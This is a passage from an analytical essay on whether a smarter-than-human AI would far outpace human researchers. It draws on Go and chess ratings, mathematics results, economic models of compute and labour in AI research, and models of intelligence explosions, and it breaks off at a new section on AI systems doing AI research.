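Under the Elo formula, a player with a 200-point lead should win about 76 per cent of games. A 400-point lead gives odds of 10 to 1, or about 91 per cent, and an 800-point lead gives 100 to 1. The larger AlphaGo Zero was rated 5,185 and Master 4,858, so the formula predicts 87 wins in 100 games for AlphaGo Zero, close to the 89 it actually won.

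The 100–0 result suggests a gap of at least about 600 Elo points, but it doesn't show how much larger the gap was. If the older AlphaGo had a 3 per cent chance of winning each game, as a 600-point gap implies, it would still lose all 100 about one time in twenty.

A player can gain a 400-point lead with moves that are only slightly better than its opponents', not ten times as good. In Go, a win by half a point counts the same as a large win, so a small advantage on each of a couple of hundred moves can make victory nearly certain. Research has no opponent to beat, and an idea slightly better than the best human idea doesn't make the human one worthless. A machine with a similar lead over researchers might therefore produce much more than they do, or only a little more.

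AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) gives a rating of 3,558 for the top program in July 2020 and 2,882 for the highest-rated human, Magnus Carlsen in 2014. If the two ratings were on the same scale, the 676-point gap would mean odds of about 49 to 1 in the program's favor. The gap is only a rough guide to how a program would do against Carlsen, because programs earn their ratings mostly by playing other programs, while he earned his by playing people. Adding 300 points to every program's rating would widen the gap without changing any prediction about games between programs.

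### Better judgement or more calculation

Silver and colleagues tested how well AlphaGo Zero plays on judgement alone, by having its network play the move it rated highest without searching ahead. Its rating fell from 5,185 to 3,055, still only 89 points below the program that beat the European champion in 2015, which did search. The network's instant judgement was about as good as a strong professional's considered play, so AlphaGo Zero was better at judging positions as well as faster. It also ran on four specialised chips, compared with 48 for the version that beat Lee.

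Its learning looks less impressive. A professional who played three games a day for 50 years would play about 55,000 games, and the program played roughly 90 times that many in three days. It practised extremely fast, but it was a poor learner by Chollet's later definition of intelligence.

Chess programs show a similar mixture. A forum test, *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware*, attributes 30 to 50 per cent of the programs' recent rating gains to faster computers and the rest to better software. The test used fast games, and the shares might differ in slow ones. Am I Stronger Yet's *We're Finding Out What Humans are Bad At* notes that brute calculation was enough to narrowly beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, but programs pulled far ahead of people only after their designers added neural networks that supply something like judgement. Even so, they can't do a champion's lifetime of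 work in a second, as a phone can do a person's lifetime of multiplication.

### Decades to cross the human range, or days

Before AlphaGo, Katja Grace asked how long AI would take to get from ordinary human level to Einstein's level. In *The slow traversal of ‘human-level’* (2015), she pointed out that chess programs took about four decades to get from beating beginners to beating Kasparov. AI Impacts later measured how long similar progress took in other tasks.

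| Task | Range that machines crossed | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Chess | beginner to above the best human | about 49 years (1957–2006) |
| Go | beginner to above the best human | over 30 years (before 1987 to 2017) |
| StarCraft, a strategy video game | beginner to high professional | about 20 years (1998–2018) |
| ImageNet, a test of sorting photographs | untrained person to trained person | 3 years |

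The times differ partly because the ranges of human skill being measured differ. For ImageNet, AI Impacts (2020) used a trained person who had practised the categories rather than a world champion, so the range was much narrower than in chess. For StarCraft, AI Impacts notes that the comparison depends on whether the program may give commands faster than a human hand can. Starting dates also matter, because chess programmers began when computers were extremely slow and had to wait decades for better hardware, whereas people building ImageNet programs had fast machines from the start.

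The dates are also approximate. The chess figure starts from a 1957 program's rating of 800, which AI Impacts took from a book that gives no source. *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (Grace, 2020) relies on informed guesses about the early programs because they didn't play in human tournaments.

Chess programs' ratings show no sign of a jump or a barrier at the level of the best humans. The best program's rating rose by about 43 points a year between 1957 and 2006, when it passed the highest human rating, and by about 47 points a year from then until 2020. The two rates aren't strictly comparable because the ratings come from different lists. At 45 points a year, a program takes more than four years to go from 100 points below the champion to 100 above, and its expected score against the champion rises from 36 per cent to 64 per cent over that time.

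Go programs improved faster at the end, when a new method took them past the best humans without stalling at the top of the human range. AlphaGo's rating rose by about 600 points between its matches against the European champion in October 2015 and Lee Sedol in March 2016, and the later version Master was over 1,100 points higher still by January 2017. Slate Star Codex's *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* (2017) puts the time from never having beaten a professional to beating a world champion at six months.

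Yudkowsky argued that because human brains share a design, the distance from an average person to Einstein must be tiny on any scale that includes mice. Slate Star Codex argues that this is hard to reconcile with decades of slow progress, and discusses Grace's suggestion that harmful mutations explain the mismatch. Cars of the same model can perform very differently if some have worn pistons and others have flat tyres. Similarly, the human range could be wide if people differ mostly in how many small faults they carry. A machine at the level of the best human would then be like a car with nearly everything in working order, and improving on it would require a better design.

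People needed these decades to find a good enough method and build fast enough computers, while AlphaGo Zero's three days were just the time the method took to run. AlphaGo Zero started from random moves, played like a greedy beginner after three hours, had learned the fundamentals after 19, and had passed the champion's level by 36. So the time between human-level and superhuman AI research depends on what a system still lacks when it reaches human level. The gap could be days or weeks if the system needs only more training, but it could be years if a new method is needed, unless the system helps to find one.

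### Kasparov against the World

Enough weaker players might also be able to replace a better one. In 1999 Kasparov, then the top-rated chess player, played a single game over the internet against a team called the World, made up of more than 50,000 people from over 75 countries. The team had a day for each move and played whichever got the most votes. Four young masters recommended moves, and members argued over the position on a public forum. Kasparov won after four months and 62 moves, and said he had never put so much effort into a game.

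Voting helps only when most people are more likely to be right than wrong. If 1,001 voters choose between two moves, and each independently has a 55 per cent chance of picking the better one, the majority is right about 99.9 per cent of the time. If each has a 45 per cent chance, because the worse move looks tempting, the majority is nearly always wrong, so adding voters makes the group's choice worse on the hardest moves. Discussion can fix this if one person sees the right move and can convince everyone else, which is easier in chess than in most fields because others can play out the consequences.

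The World clearly played far better than its average member, but it lost. One game is little evidence that the team was weaker than Kasparov, though. Suppose he would win a quarter of his games and draw half against a team of his own strength, but win three-quarters against a much weaker one. His victory is then three times as likely if the team was much weaker, which would move someone from even odds to 75 per cent confidence that it was. He also had the white pieces and could read the team's plans on its forum, and a vote is a crude way to combine 50,000 opinions.

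In May 2017, five leading Chinese professionals played a game against AlphaGo as a team, consulting one another, and lost. This was a single game, and they had hours to think rather than months. Establishing a qualitative difference between AI and human players would require testing a very large team with a realistic but generous amount of time, and nobody has run that experiment, even in Go.

### Sotala: expertise without human limits

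Kaj Sotala's *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* makes the best case that the step past human skill could be short outside games. It starts from psychologists' research on experts. A novice has to reason through the options, while an expert has detailed mental representations of the field and usually sees at once what matters. In an unfamiliar case, the expert uses these representations to simulate what might happen. People acquire these representations through practice with feedback.

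Sotala argues that a machine could do both parts better. According to the early preprint of *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?*, human mental simulations usually contain about three causal factors and six steps, probably because working memory is limited. Small improvements in mental simulation seem to make predictions much more accurate. In a forecasting tournament on world events, the best participants predicted events 300 days ahead more accurately than the others predicted them 100 days ahead. They had only a few hours a day for forecasting, so they probably didn't consider vastly more factors. A machine with a larger working memory might gain much more accuracy.

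Sotala's other reason is that biological limits on the brain, such as the size of the birth canal, have nothing to do with how useful thinking is. Returns to intelligence will probably fall sharply at some point, but it would be a coincidence if that point were exactly at the limit set by human biology. He allows that returns may have been diminishing all along, but that would not imply a sharp drop just above the human level.

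This is a good reason to doubt that humans are at the maximum, but a weaker reason to expect machines to pass them quickly. The preprint found no practical lower limit on the time a machine would need to become superhuman, and concluded that takeovers within days or weeks remained plausible. But the lack of a known lower limit doesn't show that the time is short, and the abstract of the revised manuscript no longer mentions days or weeks. The preprint also compares about a year of training for AlphaGo with Lee Sedol's two decades as a professional. That twentyfold advantage leaves out the decades people spent working out how to build such a program.

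Feedback may be the main constraint. Sotala cites the psychologist James Shanteau, who listed professions where experts perform well, including chess masters, mathematicians and weather forecasters, and professions where they perform badly, including stockbrokers, intelligence analysts and parole officers. Weather forecasters face the same task daily and soon learn whether they were right, while an intelligence analyst may never find out. A machine with superhuman working memory would have the same difficulty in the analyst's job.

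### Mathematics in 2026: one proof or twenty thousand attempts

Mathematics is closer to AI research than Go is, because nobody knows in advance whether its open problems have solutions. The mathematician Paul Erdős left about 1,179 problems, and people had solved around 41 per cent of them by early 2026. Noahpinion's *Superintelligence is already here, today* reports that AI tools had helped to mark about 100 of them as solved since October 2025. Most of that help was a kind of literature search that found solutions mathematicians had already published. In many other cases, language models combined existing theorems, often in conversation with a mathematician. In at least two cases, a model produced an original proof with little human input.

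The mathematician Terence Tao described this as a different way of working. People work in small groups on one hard problem for months, whereas AI can "sweep a thousand problems and pick up all the low-hanging fruit". A few of the problems are famous, but many are so obscure that hardly anyone has tried them. He gave the example of trying 20 techniques on each of 1,000 problems, or 20,000 attempts. If one attempt in a thousand works, the sweep yields about 20 solutions. A mathematician who made 50 such attempts a year would solve about one problem every 20 years, but 400 mathematicians could finish the whole sweep in a year. In this example the machine's advantage is quantitative, because enough people could have done the same work if they had thought it worth their time.

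An ability to connect distant fields might be a better candidate for a qualitative difference. A reader of Noahpinion pointed out that Andrew Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem relied on Gerhard Frey's earlier discovery of a link between the theorem and a seemingly unrelated part of mathematics. Most mathematicians know one small area well. If there are 500 such areas, there are 124,750 pairs, too many for specialists to meet and discuss each one. A system that knew all 500 areas could look for links between any of them. Its advantage would be breadth of knowledge, though, and it might be no better than a good mathematician at using a link once it had found one.

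A list of solved problems doesn't show whether greater ability or more attempts produced the solutions, unless the failures are counted too. Suppose a weak system solves a certain problem once in 1,000 attempts on average, and a strong one solves it half the time. Given 1,000 attempts, the weak system has a 63 per cent chance of at least one success, so more attempts can substitute for ability. If the weak system failed a million times on a problem that the strong one usually solved, that would be good evidence of a threshold. Tao was describing the systems of early 2026, and stronger ones have followed. Judging whether the newer systems are better at mathematics or just make more attempts also requires counting their attempts, costs and failures.

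Noahpinion suggests that persistence may always be most of what machines add. Humans may already be near the theoretical maximum at intuition and judgement, in which case future AI would combine roughly human-level reasoning with a computer's speed and memory. The four-step argument would then fail for intuition and judgement, which choosing a research direction seems to need. Go is evidence against such a limit, because its players prized intuition and a machine's instant judgement matched a professional's careful thought. Am I Stronger Yet also sees no evidence that people are near a limit in managing research or explaining data, because evolution never selected them for either. But both points concern what is possible in principle, and better-than-human judgement might still be hard for a machine to learn.

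### When checking an answer is expensive

The main objection to all these precedents is that their results were easy to check. A Go game has a clear winner as soon as it ends. A computer can check a proof written in a formal language. A mathematician can read a proof that isn't, but reading 1,000 wrong proofs at one a day to find a right one would take about four working years. An idea for building AGI may need a large experiment to show whether it works. If each of AlphaGo Zero's 4.9 million games had taken a month, playing 1,000 at a time would have taken about 400 years.

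Am I Stronger Yet argues that the easier a task is to measure, the easier it is to automate. Sotala went further in a footnote, saying that the AI methods of the time could truly master basically only fields with objective measures of success. Successes at games and proofs are therefore a biased sample, because they come from the tasks where machines had the best chance. They would look much the same whether or not machines could become superhuman at research with slow and expensive tests.

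One reply is that much AI research can also be tested with little compute. Silver and colleagues found that the two design changes were worth about 600 points each by training four networks on the same set of games and playing them against one another. A system could practise on thousands of small experiments like that, or on making code run faster. But a change that helps a small model may not help a large one, and only a large experiment can show which changes carry over.

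An AI system could practise predicting experimental results without running new experiments. Chess players improve by covering up a grandmaster's next move, predicting it, and then looking. An AI system could do the same with old research by reading the design of an experiment, predicting the result and checking. This would train a kind of judgement that is valuable because tests are expensive, and the system could study far more past experiments than any person. But researchers publish successes more readily than failures, and nobody has yet tried the ideas that would matter most, so past results can't show how well the system would predict the results of those ideas.

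Automation can also let an AI run far more experiments than a human researcher. Noahpinion describes a project in which OpenAI's GPT-5, connected to an automated biology laboratory, proposed experiments, learned from the results and cut the cost of producing a protein by 40 per cent. One commentator estimated that it tested 6,000 combinations in each round, while a human researcher might manage 20 or 30 in a good month. The project succeeded largely because of the number of attempts, which required a laboratory that could run thousands of tests at once. It is much harder to do large AI training runs in such numbers, because computing power for experiments is scarce.

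Human researchers face the same shortage of experiments, so the shortage doesn't by itself cancel a smarter system's advantage. When a laboratory can run only ten large experiments a year, choosing them well matters more than if it could run ten thousand. A machine that chose much better than people could be far ahead of them even if its experiments ran no faster. Neither Go nor the Erdős problems tested that skill much, because a program that can play 19 games a second, or try every technique on every problem, rarely has to choose which attempts to make.

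## 2020 to 2026: whether better researchers can do what more researchers cannot

If enough ordinary researchers can always replace a brilliant one, then enough copies of a weaker AI could get the same results as a smarter-than-human one. Economists have long studied how much progress extra research effort produces, and since 2025 several people have applied their methods to AI research. New ideas get harder to find, and testing them takes computing power, which limits both human and AI researchers.

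The economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb measured the first limit in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020). Thorstad's figure of an eighteenfold fall in semiconductor research productivity comes from this paper, and it amounts to a halving roughly every ten years. For the American economy as a whole, they found that research productivity halves every 13 years, so research effort has to double that often just to keep incomes growing at the same rate.

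The problems may have become harder, or the extra researchers may have duplicated one another's work. Harder problems would also slow a better researcher, though perhaps by less. A single mind doing the work of 18 people could avoid duplication, because it would know what it had already tried.

### More labour with the same compute

The other limit is experiment compute, the computing power available for running AI experiments. A company with unlimited programmers and no computers would learn very little about which training methods work. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, combine compute and labour with a standard formula from economics:

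F = [γK^ρ + (1 − γ)L^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

F is effective research effort, K is experiment compute and L is research labour, whether human or AI. The weight γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much compute counts relative to labour. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily compute and labour can replace each other. If researchers' pay rises by 1 per cent relative to the price of compute, a company minimising its costs will raise its ratio of compute to researchers by σ per cent. When σ is above 1, enough labour can make up for a shortage of compute, but when it is below 1, a shortage of either limits F, however plentiful the other is.

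With σ = 0.5 and equal weights, ρ is −1 and the formula becomes F = 1/(0.5/K + 0.5/L). A company that starts with one unit of each has an F of 1. If its computing power stays fixed, ten times as many researchers raise F to 1.82, a hundred times as many to 1.98, and an unlimited number to 2. After the first few doublings, extra researchers add little because they don't have enough computing power to work with.

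If the researchers chose their experiments so well that each was worth five of the old ones, K would effectively be 5 and the ceiling on F would rise from 2 to 10. The original number of researchers would only raise F to 1.67, because labour would then be the scarce input, but ten times as many would raise it to 6.7. Better choices and more labour therefore make each other more useful, and an AI system that chose well and ran in many copies would supply both.

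Even so, a ceiling of 10 instead of 2 is only a quantitative difference, because ordinary researchers at their ceiling could do in five years what the better group does in one. The difference becomes qualitative only if the ratio is so large that ordinary researchers would need an unrealistic amount of time, or if they would never choose to run the experiment that matters.

The ceiling also depends heavily on σ. With equal weights, unlimited labour multiplies output by at most 1.3 if σ is 0.25, by 16 if it is 0.8, and by 512 if it is 0.9. If σ is 1 or more, there is no ceiling. The formula assumes σ stays the same however lopsided the mix becomes. Nobody has been able to check this for the enormous quantities of labour AI might supply.

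### Two estimates that disagree

Whitfill and Wu estimated σ, the elasticity of substitution between compute and labour, from 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay over that time, and the companies bought far more of it per employee. This gave an estimate of 2.58, which would mean a shortage of compute can't stop progress if there is enough labour.

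They then made a second estimate that counts experiments instead of raw compute, because an experiment on a model close to the size of the largest ones takes more compute as those models grow. This gave an elasticity of −0.10. The formula doesn't allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

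The first version tracks the price of compute, and the second tracks the price of a full-scale test. If the price of compute falls to a tenth while the largest models come to need a hundred times as much of it, compute is cheaper but a full-scale test costs ten times what it did. A company that spends a growing share of its budget on compute seems to be switching to the cheaper input in the first version, but in the second it seems to be paying more because staff can't replace what it's buying.

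Whitfill and Wu don't claim to know which version is right, and their data can't settle it. They had no yearly figures for experiment compute, so they assumed that every company always used a third as much compute for research as for training its main models, a ratio that one news outlet reported for OpenAI in 2024. This implies that the number of full-scale experiments never changed, which is a serious weakness in an estimate of how companies respond when such experiments become more expensive. The first estimate is also fragile, because it fell to 0.89, slightly below the dividing line, when they priced compute differently. Even then, with equal weights, the ceiling would be about 300 times the starting output and would hardly matter for years.

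The second version gives the most discouraging estimate of what adding researchers can do, but it also leaves the most room for better researchers to help. It includes a number, *x*, for how much people can learn from small experiments. If a test at a thousandth of full scale is as informative as a full-scale one, *x* is 1,000 and the company can run a thousand useful experiments with the compute needed for one at full scale. Whitfill and Wu keep *x* fixed, but a system better than people at judging which small results would hold at full scale would raise it, and doubling *x* doubles the number of useful experiments.

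### What AI researchers expected

Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) reports interviews with five current or former employees of leading AI companies. The interviewer asked them in March 2024 to imagine that their company had replaced each employee with 30 digital copies, each equally skilled and thinking 30 times as fast. The company would then have 900 times as much labour, while its compute for experiments and training kept growing at the usual rate.

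| Researcher | Progress at the usual pace, and the time it would take in the scenario | Speed-up of experimental work from better design |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 years in 2; 10 years in 4 or 5; 30 years in 10 | 15 per cent |
| 2 | 5 years in 18 months | less than from fixing all bugs |
| 3 | 60 years in 3 | 2 to 4 times |
| 4 | 3 years in about 4 months; 10 years in 3 or 4 | 2 to 5 times |
| 5 | 3 years in 1; 10 years in 1 or 2 | 10 to 15 per cent |

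Forethought summarises the answers as progress between 2 and 20 times as fast. These gains are much smaller than the 900-fold increase in labour, and most of the researchers said this was because experiments take time to run on a limited number of computers. In the formula with equal weights, the gains correspond to a σ between about 0.5 and 0.93. The answers were rough guesses by five people the interviewer knew through professional contacts, and Forethought thinks they best represent researchers who expect fast progress.

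The scenario adds labour without adding ability, so any improvement in the choice of experiments comes from more time to think. Two of the five expected this improvement alone to speed up experimental work at least twofold. If they are right, people can partly make up for a lack of judgement by spending longer on each decision, which counts against a qualitative difference.

Their disagreement about experiment design matters even more for a smarter system. One researcher thought that near-perfect choices would not be "that much better than what competent researchers already do", reasoning that many people already choose well and that noise in the results limits how well anyone could choose. Another suspected that a few experiments provide most of the value. If 1 per cent of them provide half of it, someone who could identify that 1 per cent in advance would learn fifty times as much per experiment.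 But a very uneven distribution doesn't show that anyone could identify the best experiments in advance, because they may look like the others until the results come in.

Researchers already rely heavily on small experiments to get around a shortage of compute, but the results can mislead. One interviewee pointed out that training a model on people's ratings of its answers works for GPT-3 and GPT-4 but might not improve the much smaller GPT-1 or GPT-2. A thousand researchers testing the method on small models could all have rejected it. Someone who understood why it failed on those models might have seen that it would work on a larger one.

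### When a crowd can replace one good researcher

Even with plenty of compute, a larger number of weaker researchers can replace a stronger one only under certain conditions. In the earlier ten-step example, the weaker researcher succeeds once in 1,024 attempts and the stronger one 10.7 per cent of the time. About 116 weaker researchers, each making one independent attempt, would have the same 10.7 per cent chance of at least one success, so on these numbers a company could hire them instead of the stronger researcher.

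But attempts are rarely independent, because researchers read the same papers and learn the same methods. Suppose all 116 researchers rely on one assumption that has a 5 per cent chance of being true. If it is true, each has about a one in 51 chance of succeeding, and if it is false, they all fail. Each person's overall chance is still one in 1,024, but the group's chance can never exceed 5 per cent, even with a million members. This problem might be worse for copies of a single AI system than for people, because the copies share all their training.

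Researchers also have to recognise which ideas work. If that takes a large experiment for each finished idea, and the company can run only ten a year, the weaker researchers will need about a century on average to find one that works, however many of them there are. The stronger researcher would need a little over nine tests on average, or about 11 months. Hiring more people produces more ideas but no more tests, so a difference in ability that looked quantitative becomes nearly qualitative. This is the best reason in these models to expect a smarter system to achieve something that a larger staff could not, but it holds only if tests are both scarce and unavoidable.

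The result changes if researchers can check each step as they go. If three of the weaker researchers work together and can tell at each step whether any of them has got it right, their chance per step rises from 50 to 87.5 per cent. They finish all ten steps 26 per cent of the time, more than twice as often as the stronger researcher working alone. A mathematician can check each line of a proof, but someone designing a training method may not discover that step three was wrong until the model is finished.

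If no one on a team can do a necessary step, more attempts by the same people won't help. But the team needs only one member who can do each step, and a larger team is more likely to have one. If ability follows a bell curve, the best of 1,000 people is on average about 3.2 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of a million about 4.9. Making the team a thousand times larger therefore raises the ability of its best member by only about 1.6 standard deviations, and a company can't do this many times before it runs out of people.

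### Models that count researchers

Most mathematical models of an intelligence explosion leave these conditions out. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, consider what would happen once AI systems could do all AI research, with a fixed stock of computers. Better software would let the same computers run more AI researchers, who would improve the software further. But each improvement is harder to find than the last, which would slow this process.

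The balance between these forces depends on *r*, the number of times software efficiency doubles when the total research effort so far doubles. If AI systems do all the research and their number grows in line with efficiency, each doubling of the total effort takes 2^(1−*r*) times as long as the one before. With an *r* of 1.2, each doubling takes 13 per cent less time than the last, so if the first takes a year, the fifth takes about seven months. With an *r* of 0.8, each takes 15 per cent longer, and the fifth takes about 21 months. Doublings get faster if *r* is above 1 and slower if it is below 1, but when *r* is only just above 1 they speed up gradually.

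Eth and Davidson conclude that software has probably improved fast enough to put *r* above 1. In image recognition, for example, the computing power needed to run a program at a given level of performance fell to one-eighteenth between 2012 and 2017. They accept that a shortage of compute for experiments and months-long training runs would slow progress, but think more efficient software could shorten both the experiments and the training runs. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) lists other central estimates of *r*, from 0.83 for computer chess to 1.89 for language models. Most of the ranges around these estimates include 1.

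Historical estimates of this kind come from a period when companies were also buying more compute. If many of the improvements depended on larger experiments, they would have come more slowly with a fixed stock of computers, and the true *r* for software alone would be lower.

### Alec Radford and the first-year students

A model that measures research in units of labour treats any researcher as equal to some number of worse ones. Tadepalli points out that, under such a model, some number of first-year computer-science students would together do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Tadepalli finds that implausible.

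The example relies on intuition rather than data, and the answer depends on whether the students have time to improve. Given ten years to learn, some of a hundred thousand students would become researchers as good as Radford. If they had to work for one year at their present level, they might write a lot of competent code and never think of the right project. The objection is strongest for work like Radford's, where the hard part was seeing that a simple method was worth pursuing.

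Tadepalli replaces the single quantity with two, capability and efficiency. Capability is the share of AI research tasks that AI systems can do at all. Efficiency is how much research a given amount of computing power yields on those tasks. Raising efficiency is like adding more AI workers, while raising capability lets them do more kinds of work.

A large increase in research requires both AI systems that can do most of the tasks and enough computing power to run them. If AI can do half the tasks, even an unlimited number of AI systems raises total research only about sixfold, because people still have to do the other half. If it can do nine-tenths of them, the limit is about 370 times, since all the human researchers can concentrate on the remaining tenth. These figures use Tadepalli's central value of 0.61 for how easily one task can replace another. Scarce computing power limits research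 even if AI can do almost everything. A company with 1,000 people and enough computers to run the AI equivalent of 2,000 more can do at most the work of 3,000.

He measured capability by the length of task that AI systems can complete, which, by METR's figures, had doubled every 131 days since 2023. He attributed 46 per cent of that growth to better software and the rest to more compute. Under his assumption about how research time divides between short and long tasks, each doubling shifts about 60 per cent of the remaining human work to AI. He measured efficiency mainly by how fast the cost of reaching a fixed score on a test of graduate-level science had fallen. He compared both measures with the growth in research staff at AI companies, about 2.4 times a year.

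By his central estimates, both capability and efficiency have grown fast enough to sustain an explosion. Capability has a score of 3.45 and efficiency 1.07, and both must exceed 1. When he drew all the inputs at random from their plausible ranges 200,000 times, both scores exceeded 1 in 49 per cent of cases, though he warns that this is not the probability of an explosion. His firmer finding is that efficiency is more likely to be the obstacle, because it had the lower score in 80 per cent of cases. But the estimates of efficiency growth he pooled range from about 9 per cent a year to more than threefold a year. A better figure for that input would remove nearly half of the uncertainty about the outcome.

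The two-part model improves on a simple count of researchers, but within each task it still treats a system that does outstanding work as equal to a larger number of adequate ones. So if choosing a research direction is one of the tasks, in the model enough mediocre choosers can still replace Radford at what he was good at. Tadepalli acknowledges this and says that the model leaves out an explosion driven by superhuman research taste, meaning skill at choosing which problems and experiments are worth pursuing. The model also leaves out experiment compute.

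Task length is also a doubtful measure of difficulty here. Someone who sees the trick in the puzzle of the fly and the cyclists can solve it in a few seconds, while someone who doesn't may never solve it. Some steps in AI research are probably like that, and a system could complete week-long programming jobs without being any closer to making those steps.

### Extrapolating from the best human researchers

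Research taste is central to the forecast that Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland published in 2025 with *AI 2027*, a scenario of rapid AI progress. They define a superhuman AI researcher as a system that can do the job of the best human AI researcher, but faster and cheaply enough to run in many copies. A superintelligent AI researcher is vastly better than the best human, which means, roughly, that its lead over the best researcher at an AI company is twice that researcher's lead over a median colleague.

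Their forecast treats taste as a multiplier on the progress made from experiments. A researcher who chooses experiments that are three times as informative makes three times as much progress with the same compute, just as better choices raised the ceiling in the formula from 2 to 10. They estimated that the superhuman researcher would make progress in AI algorithms about 25 times as fast as human researchers alone, and the superintelligent one about 250 times as fast. Both numbers are judgements, since nobody had a system of either kind to measure.

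Such estimates are very sensitive to how much the best researchers differ from the rest. Suppose the machine's lead over the best researcher is twice as large, on a logarithmic scale, as the best researcher's lead over the median. If the best researcher's choices are worth three times the median researcher's, the machine's are worth nine times the best researcher's. If they are worth ten times the median's, the machine's are worth a hundred times the best researcher's. But if competent researchers already make close to the best possible choices, as one of Forethought's interviewees thought, a machine has almost no room to do better.

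In *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?*, an essay for the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, Greenblatt (2025) tries to estimate how quickly AI would move beyond the best people. He measures progress in effective compute, which counts a software improvement as the extra computing power that would have had the same effect. He guesses that once AI does all AI research, each tenfold increase in effective compute from better software would give three times as many copies of the AI, each 1.25 times as fast and about 1.2 standard deviations more able, measured by the spread of ability among people in a profession.

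The 1.2 comes from several rough comparisons. GPT-4 had perhaps 10 to 30 times the effective compute of GPT-3.5 and did about one standard deviation better on exams for which the spread of human scores is known. The gain was 0.5 standard deviations on the SAT and 1.2 on the LSAT, the law school admission exam. Three successive OpenAI reasoning models each did about one standard deviation better than the last on programming and mathematics contests. AlphaGo Zero's training suggests 2 to 4 standard deviations per tenfold increase, and the correlation between brain size and IQ suggests 2 to 6. Greenblatt calls the error bars huge.

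He gives the example of a profession of two million people, whose best member is about five standard deviations above the median. Someone six standard deviations above it would be the best in about 500 Earths, each with its own two million people in the profession. By the same arithmetic, a system 1.2 standard deviations above our best person would be the best in about 1,800 Earths. If one tenfold improvement adds those 1.2 standard deviations, no company could get the same ability by recruiting.

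How much greater ability helps depends on how far the important problems lie beyond the best human. In the earlier example, a project counts as a breakthrough only if it is four standard deviations above the ordinary researcher's average. If that researcher's projects improved by 1.2 standard deviations, the share that were breakthroughs would rise from 3 in 100,000 to about 1 in 400, or 80 times as many. For someone whose average was already two standard deviations higher, the same improvement would raise the share from 2.3 to 21 per cent, only nine times as many. A standard deviation in exam scores also may not equal a standard deviation in the quality of research projects.

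Greenblatt expects the benefits of greater ability to continue somewhat past human level, because the best researchers at AI companies get much more from their experiments than median ones do. But he thinks it plausible that the benefits fall off sharply soon after that. He also considered measuring ability by rank, where a tenfold improvement moves a system up the order by a factor of 20, say from 1,000th to 50th. He thinks this probably works better near the top of the human range and worse beyond it. The two measures give similar results for ordinary professionals but very different ones for machines, so we can't use data on people to decide which measure to use for machines.

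He guesses that the first year after full automation would bring six tenfold improvements, or 7.2 standard deviations. The systems would start half a standard deviation below the best human AI researchers and end far above the human range. This estimate covers many rounds of progress by a workforce that he puts at the equivalent of a million researchers at the start. The first 1.2 standard deviations are more relevant than the last six to the claim that a system *slightly* above human level would be far better at research.

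### Why an explosion needs shorter generations

Whether progress keeps accelerating after that also depends on how long each round takes. The philosopher Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, starts from an equation that many of these models share, in which capability *A* grows at a rate of *kA*^*p*. Growth is exponential if *p* is 1, but if *p* is even slightly greater, *A* becomes infinite on a definite date, which mathematicians call a singularity. Nobody expects anything real to become infinite, but the curve might fit well until some limit stops the growth.

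Ord shows that the proportional growth rate of *A* can keep rising while *A* stays finite at every date. This happens, for example, if *A* grows at a rate of *A* log *A*. *A* could grow this way if it is the number of AI researchers and each one becomes slightly more productive as the total grows, because they learn from one another.

These equations describe continuous change, but AI systems come in generations, and each one must exist before it can help build the next. Ord calls the time between generations the generation time. He proves that a singularity requires generation times to shrink so fast that infinitely many of them add up to a finite total, and that the total improvement must have no upper limit. Times of a half, a quarter, an eighth of a year and so on add up to one year, so they meet the first condition. Times of one year, a half, a third, a quarter and so on also get shorter,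 but their total grows without limit.

The size of each improvement matters little to this result. The first series of times gives a singularity even if each generation adds only the same fixed amount, while the second gives none even if each generation exceeds the last by an astronomical factor. The example of computing speeds that double in ever shorter times, which Chalmers called a speed explosion, works for this reason.

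Ord thinks it very unlikely that developers could make generation times arbitrarily short, because training and testing a model take time. If no generation can take less than a month, there can be at most 12 a year. If each is 50 per cent better than the last, capability would rise about 130-fold in a year, which is extremely fast but still exponential. He finds it plausible that growth would accelerate while automation shortened the generations, continue at a steady, much higher rate once they could get no shorter, and finally level off.

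His result separates how much a system can improve its successor from whether progress accelerates, two questions that people tend to merge when they talk about an "intelligence explosion". A system with far better research taste than any human could make one enormous improvement and then wait six months for its successor to finish training. But growth could in principle accelerate even if a system had no better taste than a good researcher, provided it made each generation train faster. The four-step argument is about the first kind of advantage, and most of the models are about the second. Ord notes that when *A* stands for efficiency, a model describes a "labour explosion", and that no one has yet modelled an actual explosion of intelligence. He regards the efficiency models as something of a lower bound, since AI researchers could also choose to work on making their successors smarter.

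He also doubts that measurements of past progress can show whether an explosion is coming. Returns above 1 over a few years are some evidence for one, but a singularity depends on the entire future course of growth, and faster growth at one stage can make up for weak growth at another. Tadepalli's calculation avoids this problem only by assuming that the relationships he measured never change.

In Ord's view, none of this makes a slower process safe. If AI systems made research only ten times as fast, with no further acceleration, each year would bring a decade of progress.

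## Since 2025: AI systems at work on AI research, compared with human researchers

Anyone modeling an intelligence explosion has to assume how good AI systems will be at AI research. Since 2025, AI companies have given their systems a growing share of that research, and several groups have compared the results with those of human researchers. None of these systems is known to exceed the best humans in general ability, so the comparisons can't directly test whether a smarter-than-human AI would be far better than people at building AGI. But they show where AI systems overtake human researchers first, and whether the lead comes from speed, greater numbers or better ideas.

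### Speed: the same work in less time

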